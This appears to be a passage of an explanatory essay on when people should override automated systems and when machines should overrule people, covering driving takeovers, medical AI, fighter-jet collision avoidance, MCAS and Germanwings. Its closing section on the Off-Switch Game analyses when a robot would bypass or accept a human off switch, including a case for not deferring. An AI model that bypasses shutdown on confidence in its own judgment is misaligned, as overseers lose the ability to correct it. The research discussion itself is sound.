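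In the example, the machine also makes six errors with high confidence, and nobody reviews those. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for SNAP, the US food aid programme, where the software cannot detect some types of payment error. Even when it flagged every error of the types it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target. When staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 27 reached it. A hospital that uses selective deferral should likewise have people check some of the cases the machine decided with high confidence.

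### Drivers who have to take over

A takeover request is a form of selective deferral. The automated driving system (ADS) drives until it detects that it is about to reach a limit, then prompts the fallback user to take control.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It defines takeover time as the time between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The average was 2.72 seconds in an analysis of 520 cases that the paper cites, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 100 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 700 metres in 19.79 seconds.

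A minority of drivers take much longer than average to take over, so a deadline based on the average would leave them too little time. Researchers often allow seven seconds. Some of the work that Liang and colleagues reviewed suggests that this is too short for most drivers on real roads, or that drivers still have a poor grasp of the traffic around them when the seven seconds end. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

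Some cars have given far less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly have been too late.

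Responding quickly does not guarantee a safe result. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars had level 2 systems, which require constant supervision, and drivers could take over without being asked. Wang and Zhou analysed the 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or behind another vehicle, leaving out those made to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light.

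In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of those cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

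These figures don't show that the drivers made things worse. People take over because the gap ahead is closing, and it keeps closing until they have braked hard enough. Wang and Zhou also found that takeovers were more likely when the car was approaching the vehicle ahead more aggressively than their model of human braking predicted, so drivers seem to have had good reason to intervene. To calculate c and f, researchers would also need to know what the automation would have done if the driver hadn't intervened.

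Long periods without driving make it harder for a driver to take over well. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared supervising a self-driving car with driving by hand, among people keeping to their usual sleep schedules. They felt sleepier, dozed off more often, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention when supervising. A better automated driving system makes this problem worse, because the driver has less to do and requests to take over come further apart.

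Drivers also differ in ability. *Highly automated driving* reports that working memory was the main predictor of whether people avoided a collision after taking over, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Manufacturers can't select buyers by working memory, so the car needs a safe fallback for people who fail to respond. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator in which people could recline and sometimes sleep. The car gave them 30 seconds to take over and came to a standstill at the end. With such a stop, not every driver has to respond in time, although stopping on a fast road may itself be dangerous.

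### Doctors who trust the machine too much or too little

Automation bias lowers c, because people let through errors they could have caught. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this with students in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to point out an event, they missed the event 41% of the time, while students without the aid missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

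Experienced doctors are vulnerable too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms to a standard category of cancer risk. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from AI, but the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The results give a direct estimate of c and f. Rearranging the condition shows that overriding helps only when the machine's error rate is above f ÷ (c + f), the threshold listed in the last column.

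| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was wrong (c) | Wrong when the suggestion was right (f) | Error rate above which overriding helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

Even the very experienced group would have improved on the machine only if it had been wrong more than about a quarter of the time. The table probably overstates the harm from their overrides, since changing a mammogram's rating by one category does not always change what happens to the patient. Its figures also come from a laboratory exercise in which no patient was at risk.

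Doctors can also ignore a machine that is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions, even though a radiologist and a program looking at the same X-ray share much of their evidence. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless doctors can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a doctor or the AI alone than to a doctor assisted by AI.

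Randomised trials with chatbots have had mixed results. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The same group later tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and further care, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without. GPT-4 is now old, but the first trial shows that giving doctors a more accurate adviser doesn't automatically make them more accurate.

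A form of selective deferral worked better in a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk, sent the low-risk ones to one radiologist and the high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI required 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group.

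Finding more cancers is useful only if they would otherwise have caused harm, so the researchers also counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better, and it has not shown a difference in deaths. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial also provides little evidence about what would happen if nobody could overrule a low score.

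### Microsoft's simulated patients

AI systems now do much better than individual doctors on some diagnostic tests. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a comparison that used records of real emergency patients, published in April 2026 by a team at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At triage, OpenAI's o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for a doctor. The model used only text, without a doctor's help.

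The gap was much larger in a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnoses simulated patients. Microsoft published the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with very little information and has to ask questions, order tests and decide when to give a diagnosis. A program called the Gatekeeper answers from the published case and invents plausible results for tests that the case does not mention. Another program judges the final diagnosis.

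MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. The doctors worked alone, whereas hospitals normally call in specialists for hard cases. The study did not measure whether any patient would have lived longer.

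It also did not measure overriding, because no doctor saw the system's diagnosis and decided whether to accept it. We therefore can't calculate c or f from the scores of 83% and 36%. The 36% of cases that doctors diagnosed correctly might all be cases that MAI-DxO also got right, in which case doctors could correct none of its errors, or they might include many that it got wrong.

By a rough calculation, MAI-DxO would get 170 of 1,000 such cases wrong. If doctors could correct 36% of those, the same share as they diagnose correctly overall, they would fix about 61 errors. This assumption is generous, because the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder than average. Even so, overriding would help only if doctors wrongly reversed fewer than 61 of the 830 correct diagnoses, or about 7%. That would be difficult, because their own diagnoses would differ from most of the correct ones.

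Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will use the system while doctors assess them independently. Researchers could compare the results case by case to see how many of the system's errors the doctors would have avoided. To measure f, they would also have to show doctors the system's diagnosis and record what the doctors changed.

### What hundreds of experiments found

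Many other experiments have let a person make the final decision after seeing a machine's answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

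People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, human overrides of the same AI improved results in one task and worsened them in another. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds.

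| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The machine made 27 errors per 100 decisions in each task. In the bird task, people removed 17 more errors than they added, so they must have caught at least 63% of the machine's errors. In the hotel review task, they added four more errors than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

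The average loss may not have applied to the newest systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no clear effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. Many of the tasks in the experiments were also unrelated to survival, and many participants were online workers with little at stake.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using AI agents to find and analyse studies. Their October 2026 update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This loss was somewhat larger than in the 2024 analysis.

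The combination of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. This supports dividing tasks, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons don't establish the cause, since the experiments also differed in other ways. The results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. A hospital can't infer from the average that its own doctors do harm when they override the AI, but it has good reason not to assume that they help.

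### Failures that average accuracy hides

Defenders of human overrides can accept all of this and still object that e is an average. A machine that is right 98% of the time may be wrong about nearly everyone with an unusual condition, or may work well for months and then fail in hundreds of cases at once after a faulty update. Most experiments include few such failures, so they may underestimate the value of a person who can recognise them.

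Unusual patients are the easier problem. The cancer nurse in California who distrusted a sepsis alert knew that her patient's leukaemia could produce blood results like those of sepsis. If such alerts are usually wrong for patients with leukaemia, e is high in that group, and a nurse who overrides them can do a lot of good even if she is no better than the software at detecting sepsis in other patients.

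However, people do not reliably notice when a machine faces a case it cannot handle. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment by Han Liu and colleagues, who tested people and AI on examples unlike those the AI had learned from. On three difficult tasks, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone, even though the unfamiliar examples should have favoured the people. The students in Skitka's flight task also missed far more events when their usually reliable aid failed to warn them.

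The kind of override people have matters when a failure affects many cases at once. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions a day and normally gets 0.2% of them wrong. On one day of the year, a faulty update makes half of its decisions wrong. It makes about 1,230 errors that year, 500 of them on that day.

A reviewer who checks every decision with c = 60% and f = 0.5% removes 300 errors on the bad day. On each ordinary day, the reviewer removes about one error and adds five, a net increase of almost 1,400 errors over the year. If someone instead lets individual decisions stand but stops the machine after the first 50 errors on the bad day, that prevents 450 errors and adds none, as long as whoever takes over makes few mistakes.

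The objection is therefore a good argument for letting people stop a machine or suspend it for one group of patients, but a weaker one for letting them veto each decision. Two earlier cases fit this. In San Francisco's power failure, the streets cleared after Waymo agreed to take its whole fleet off the road. The UK's liver formula put cancer patients at a disadvantage for years, which a surgeon considering a single offer could hardly have noticed. NHS Blood and Transplant corrected the problem by changing the formula for everyone.

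Someone has to watch for such patterns. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who monitor single outputs from those who monitor a system's results over days or weeks and can redesign or retrain it. A hospital needs both, because a doctor may see only one of the fifty errors that reveal a faulty update.

### Making overrides work better

More time helps people override better, up to a point. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over, then add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warnings left an average buffer of 6 seconds beyond an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Most of the warning was therefore time for the driver to understand the situation and steer or brake smoothly after responding. Better alerts can also help drivers use the same amount of time more effectively.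 *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites studies in which drivers did better with sound and visual signals together than with either alone, and responded faster when the alert indicated what to do.

In medicine, extra time helps most when the doctor uses it to gather evidence the machine did not have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who shares some of the AI's information but treats its opinion as independent of their own. Once the AI is capable enough, relying on it alone gives better results than having this person decide with its advice. If they share nearly all their information, this is true as soon as the AI is more capable than the person. A person who correctly allowed for the overlap would always improve the result.

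The threshold model from earlier shows how much people's overrides can improve with better evidence. Suppose f is 1% and the machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. With the original evidence, people remove about 8 errors and add 10. If new evidence doubled the precision of what they know, they would remove about 15 and still add 10. Examining the patient or repeating a blood test can provide such evidence, while looking at the same X-ray again usually provides much less. A doctor can also write down an opinion before seeing the machine's answer, so that the answer does not influence it.

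Explaining the machine's answer is a less certain remedy. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when its answers came with explanations, but that gain was measured against people working alone, so it does not show that people using AI did better than the AI alone.

Training should include cases in which the machine is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for anyone who oversees AI, and recommends that overriding it should not damage their careers. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to use an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not as thoroughly as they should have.

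People also need to keep practising without the machine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI for some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. The patients and the workload may also have changed, so AI was not necessarily the cause. If it was, using AI can reduce the skill that doctors need to overrule it.

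Often nobody checks whether an override was right, so the person who made it gets no feedback. A hospital could mix past cases with known answers into a doctor's normal work, just as airports insert images of weapons into baggage X-rays. It could then measure c from the cases the machine got wrong and f from those it got right. *Beyond Accuracy* recommends tracking how often overseers reject work that is known to be good, because a single accuracy figure can fail to show that an overseer rejects too much.

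A doctor who reviews 500 correct machine decisions would wrongly reverse about 15 of them on average if f is 3%, and 6 if f is 1.2%. Testing doctors who oversee very accurate machines requires many more cases. A doctor would have to review about 2,500 correct decisions without reversing any before a hospital could be 95% confident that f was below 0.12%.

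## When should a machine be allowed to overrule a person?

The case for letting a machine overrule a person is strongest when a crash is seconds away and the person has had a chance to prevent it but hasn't. Automatic emergency braking in cars and ground collision avoidance in fighter jets work in roughly these conditions and, like an implanted defibrillator, act without anyone's approval. The case is weaker when the machine's assessment of the situation may be wrong, or when the person has information the machine lacks.

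### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to measure the distance to an obstacle and the closing speed, then estimates the time to collision. As this time runs out, the car warns the driver, then brakes if the driver has not done so, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*. The UN regulation that applies in Europe generally requires the warning at least 0.8 seconds before braking starts. It also allows manufacturers to let the driver cancel the braking with a deliberate action, such as flooring the accelerator.

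How long a car can wait before overruling its driver and braking depends on its speed. Hard braking slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second. To stop short of a stationary vehicle, a car travelling at 25 mph must start braking about 0.7 seconds before it would hit, and a car travelling at 50 mph about 1.4 seconds before. A driver can often still swerve clear with about a second left. The car can therefore wait at 25 mph until the driver has almost no way to avoid the crash, but at 50 mph it must brake while the driver may still be about to change lanes, so it is more likely to overrule someone who has the situation under control.

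Studies of real crashes suggest that automatic braking works. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, found that cars with automatic braking and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without them. In 2022 she found about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among cars whose systems detect pedestrians, but no reduction on dark roads without street lights. Most of the crashes in these studies killed nobody, so the results don't show how many lives automatic braking saves.

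Cars also sometimes brake suddenly with no obstacle ahead. In 2024 NHTSA stepped up an investigation of nearly three million Hondas after drivers complained of this.

In May 2024 NHTSA made automatic emergency braking compulsory in new cars and light trucks from September 2029. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and start braking at up to 90 mph when it is about to hit a vehicle. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The president of the main industry association said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", and the association sued in January 2025. The court has put the case on hold while the government reviews the rule.

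False braking could change that estimate substantially, as a rough calculation shows. Americans drive cars and light trucks about three trillion miles a year, so if the rule added one false hard stop per 100,000 miles, there would be 30 million a year. If one in about 83,000 of those stops killed somebody, the deaths would cancel out the 360 lives saved.

The 2029 deadline for automatic emergency braking still stands, despite the headline of NHTSA's press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The release only proposes moving the deadline for major manufacturers to September 2031, and the public has 60 days to comment. NHTSA said that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking and its dangers.

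Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. This is consistent with NHTSA's test results, because a car can have automatic braking and still fail the rule's harder tests. If NHTSA's estimate is right, the two-year delay could eventually lead to up to about 720 additional deaths, though fewer if manufacturers comply early.

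### Pulling a fighter jet away from the ground

Fighter pilots who black out in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. The US Air Force first tried six different warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and conscious pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early.

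The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which entered service in 2014, takes control from the pilot to prevent a crash into the ground. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system locates the aircraft on the map using GPS and motion sensors, and constantly recalculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency climb immediately. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands control back to the pilot.

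Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the designers' three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The system's purpose, avoiding collisions, comes last. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's documentation for an open-source version, explains that pilots will switch off a system that keeps interfering, and it then cannot protect them. Because "do no harm" comes first, the system switches itself off when it cannot verify its sensors, since a wrong reading could make it fly the aircraft into the ground.

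To find out when pilots would regard an intervention as interference, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. They did not want to wait until less than about 1.5 seconds remained in which to avoid the ground. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that Auto-GCAS takes over at 1.5 seconds. An Air Force programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it waits until 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain. By either figure, a pilot who was going to pull up would normally have started already.

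Pilots insisted on the final say, so an early test version of the automatic ground collision avoidance system let them override it completely. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, quotes an engineer who found that an override lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The designers then stopped pilots from rolling or turning the aircraft during the recovery. Pilots can still pull up harder, or cancel the recovery by pressing a switch on the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. This keeps an accidental nudge from spoiling the recovery while letting pilots take back control at once if they want it.

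Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the figures at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. One of the rescued pilots was a trainee who blacked out during a practice fight. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, he recalls waking up as if in his own bed, with his instructor screaming "recover, recover" in his helmet.

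Some of the other pilots might have recovered on their own, so the number of saves is partly a matter of judgment. The accident record is better evidence: according to the FAA VAIL Project, no F-16 with the system had flown into the ground in more than eight years, whereas six warning systems had made no measurable difference. There is less evidence on false activations. Koltai and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said that the system did not take over sooner than they would have acted. But these pilots had helped to develop it, and pilots in ordinary squadrons may fly differently.

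Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could come to trust the system too much and fly more aggressively because they expect it to save them. The accident record suggests that this has not cancelled out the benefit. The US Navy will install the system on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week (2026). Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up work on its version after one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

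### Landing without the pilot

Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport, tells air traffic control what it is doing and lands the aircraft. An aircraft in steady flight is usually not about to hit anything, so the system has time to prompt the pilot before taking over. A pilot who recovers can cancel it with the autopilot disconnect button. King Air Magazine reports that more than 1,700 aircraft have the system.

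Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a twin-engine King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers near Denver. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* originally reported that a pilot had become incapacitated. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said only that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

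The company operating the aircraft then said both pilots had been conscious and capable throughout, as Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane but Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) reports. The cabin had suddenly lost pressure. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* says the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged.

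The landing shows that Autoland can work in a real emergency, but it did not overrule anyone, because the pilots could have cancelled it and chose not to. They might have landed safely without it. One emergency is not enough to estimate how many lives Autoland will save or how often it will take over unnecessarily.

### Überlingen: two instructions at once

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide above Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two aircraft get too close, their systems exchange signals and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crews fly the manoeuvres themselves.

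A controller in Zurich, covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died, most of them children.

The controller's instruction could have worked if the DHL plane had stayed level, but he did not know that TCAS had instructed its crew to descend. The two TCAS instructions worked only as a pair, so when one crew departed from theirs, it became dangerous for the other crew to follow theirs. The guidance available to the Russian crew was unclear about whether the controller or TCAS came first, so they were not simply reckless. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so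 would endanger the aircraft.

### The 737 MAX: software against the pilots

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a sensor measuring the angle of the Boeing 737 MAX's nose relative to the oncoming air read about 21 degrees too high. In response, the plane's automated flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots brought it back up more than 20 times before they lost control. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

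The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pulling back on the control column did not stop it. The pilots could interrupt it with the switches on the column that adjust the tail, but it started again five seconds later if the reading was still high. To stop it for good, they had to cut power to the tail's motor with a separate pair of switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening during the emergency. A different crew had used the cutoff switches to save the same aircraft the day before. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand.

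Boeing's redesigned version compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the column.

### Germanwings: a pilot who meant to crash

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Its ground warning system sounded but could not pull the aircraft up.

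A system like Auto-GCAS would probably not have stopped him either, because he could have cancelled it. Engineers had considered removing that option long before. Aviation Today (2003) described a Honeywell system that could stop terrorists and suicidal pilots, and reported that the company might first seek approval for a version that pilots could override. AeroSafety World (2008) described a similar plan, in which the disable switch might be removed once data from millions of flights had shown that the system worked without trouble. Neither Boeing nor Airbus had near-term plans for automatic ground collision avoidance when Aviation Today (2018) asked them.

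Millions of flights without a fatal fault would be far too few to justify removing the switch. A system that pilots can cancel would already prevent most accidental crashes into the ground, so removing the switch mainly adds protection against deliberate ones. Suppose a pilot deliberately crashes an airliner once in 100 million flights. Removing the switch would then save lives only if the system had fatal faults that a pilot could have prevented by cancelling it on fewer than one in 100 million flights. Three million flights without such a fault would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below one in a million. Showing that it is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million flights without such a fault, or roughly eight years of the world's airline traffic.

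Airlines can also guard against a murderous pilot by never leaving anyone alone at the controls. After the crash, Europe's aviation regulator recommended always keeping two people in the cockpit, although it later let airlines drop the practice if they had assessed the risk. With two people there, one can restrain the other, and either can still override faulty software.

### What makes an automatic intervention safe

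MCAS and Auto-GCAS both move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's approval, so that alone cannot explain why MCAS killed people and Auto-GCAS saved lives. The table compares the original MCAS with the three systems designed for emergencies.

| System | When it acts | What it relies on | How a person cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | A collision is imminent and the driver has not braked enough | Camera, radar or both | In many cars, by flooring the accelerator |
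| Auto-GCAS | An emergency climb can barely wait any longer | GPS, motion sensors and a terrain map | A switch on the stick, or a firm push |
| Autoland | Someone presses a button, or the pilot stops responding | The button, or the pilot's lack of response | The autopilot disconnect button |
| Original MCAS | The wing seems to meet the air at too steep an angle | One sensor | Two switches that cut the power to the tail's motor |

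A narrow trigger keeps the system from intervening in ordinary operation, but only if the evidence it relies on is accurate. MCAS was designed with a narrow trigger, and one broken sensor was enough to set it off. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. If the system needs two sensors to agree and they fail independently, both will be wrong on only about one flight in ten billion. However, the system will be unavailable on about two flights in 100,000, when the sensors disagree. That is acceptable if the emergency is rare and the pilot can normally fly without help. The calculation fails if one cause, such as ice, can affect both sensors.

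A machine that waits until the last possible moment to act gives the person the most time to respond. Waiting also makes mistakes less likely, because a pilot who is still diving with half a second left almost certainly needs help. But some systems have to act earlier. TCAS must give its instructions well before a collision because two airliners need time to move apart, and a fast car has to brake while the driver could still swerve. Designers of these systems have to accept either more false alarms from acting early or more crashes from acting late.

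*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends that a machine be no more assertive than necessary and defer to people. A warning is less assertive than taking control, so it makes sense to try a warning first. Warnings are not always enough, however, as the F-16's six failed warning systems show.

A person should be able to cancel a machine's intervention with one deliberate action that people would naturally try and that the machine cannot undo a few seconds later. Pushing the stick of an F-16 meets this test. Pulling back on the control column of the original 737 MAX was just as natural, but it did not stop MCAS, the software that pushed the plane's nose down.

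### The off-switch game

Engineers decide in advance when Auto-GCAS must give way to the pilot. A more capable machine might be able to decide for itself whether to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to examine when a machine would have a reason to allow this.

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U is positive if the action helps her and negative if it harms her. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human, but it is uncertain what U is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the switch.

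| Robot's choice | Result if the human would allow the action | Result if she would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A perfectly rational human allows the action when its value, U, is positive and presses the off switch when U is negative. Waiting for the human's decision therefore gives the robot the benefit of every good action without the harm of any bad one, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives.

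Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that U is 10 and a 20% chance that it is −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human will stop the action whenever it would be harmful. If the robot were certain that U was 10, waiting and acting would both be worth 10, so it would gain nothing by waiting. The robot therefore has a reason to defer because it is uncertain about what the human wants. That reason also depends on the human using the switch to stop harmful actions, since random presses would give the robot no information about U.

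People make mistakes, which weakens the result. If the human makes the wrong choice a share ε of the time, waiting in the example is worth

0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.2 × ε × 20 = 8 − 12ε

This is better than acting at once only if ε is below one third. If the robot is instead 98% sure that U is 10, the human must be wrong less than about 4% of the time. This is the same trade-off that determines when overriding reduces harm, but from the machine's side.

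Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which the human is more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] measures how steeply π rises, on average, as the action becomes more valuable to her. Pr(C) is the probability that she reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decision depends strongly on the action's value to her. The second is the expected loss from letting her reverse a choice that is good on average. Waiting for her decision is best when Δ is positive.

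"The Off-Switch Game" gives an example of a case where a machine should not let a person switch it off: a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because there is little uncertainty about what the car should do and the toddler has little idea of when to stop it. This does not apply to an adult with a physical disability, who can judge the situation well.

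A robot's uncertainty should match the information it actually has. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty makes it more likely to wait and less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

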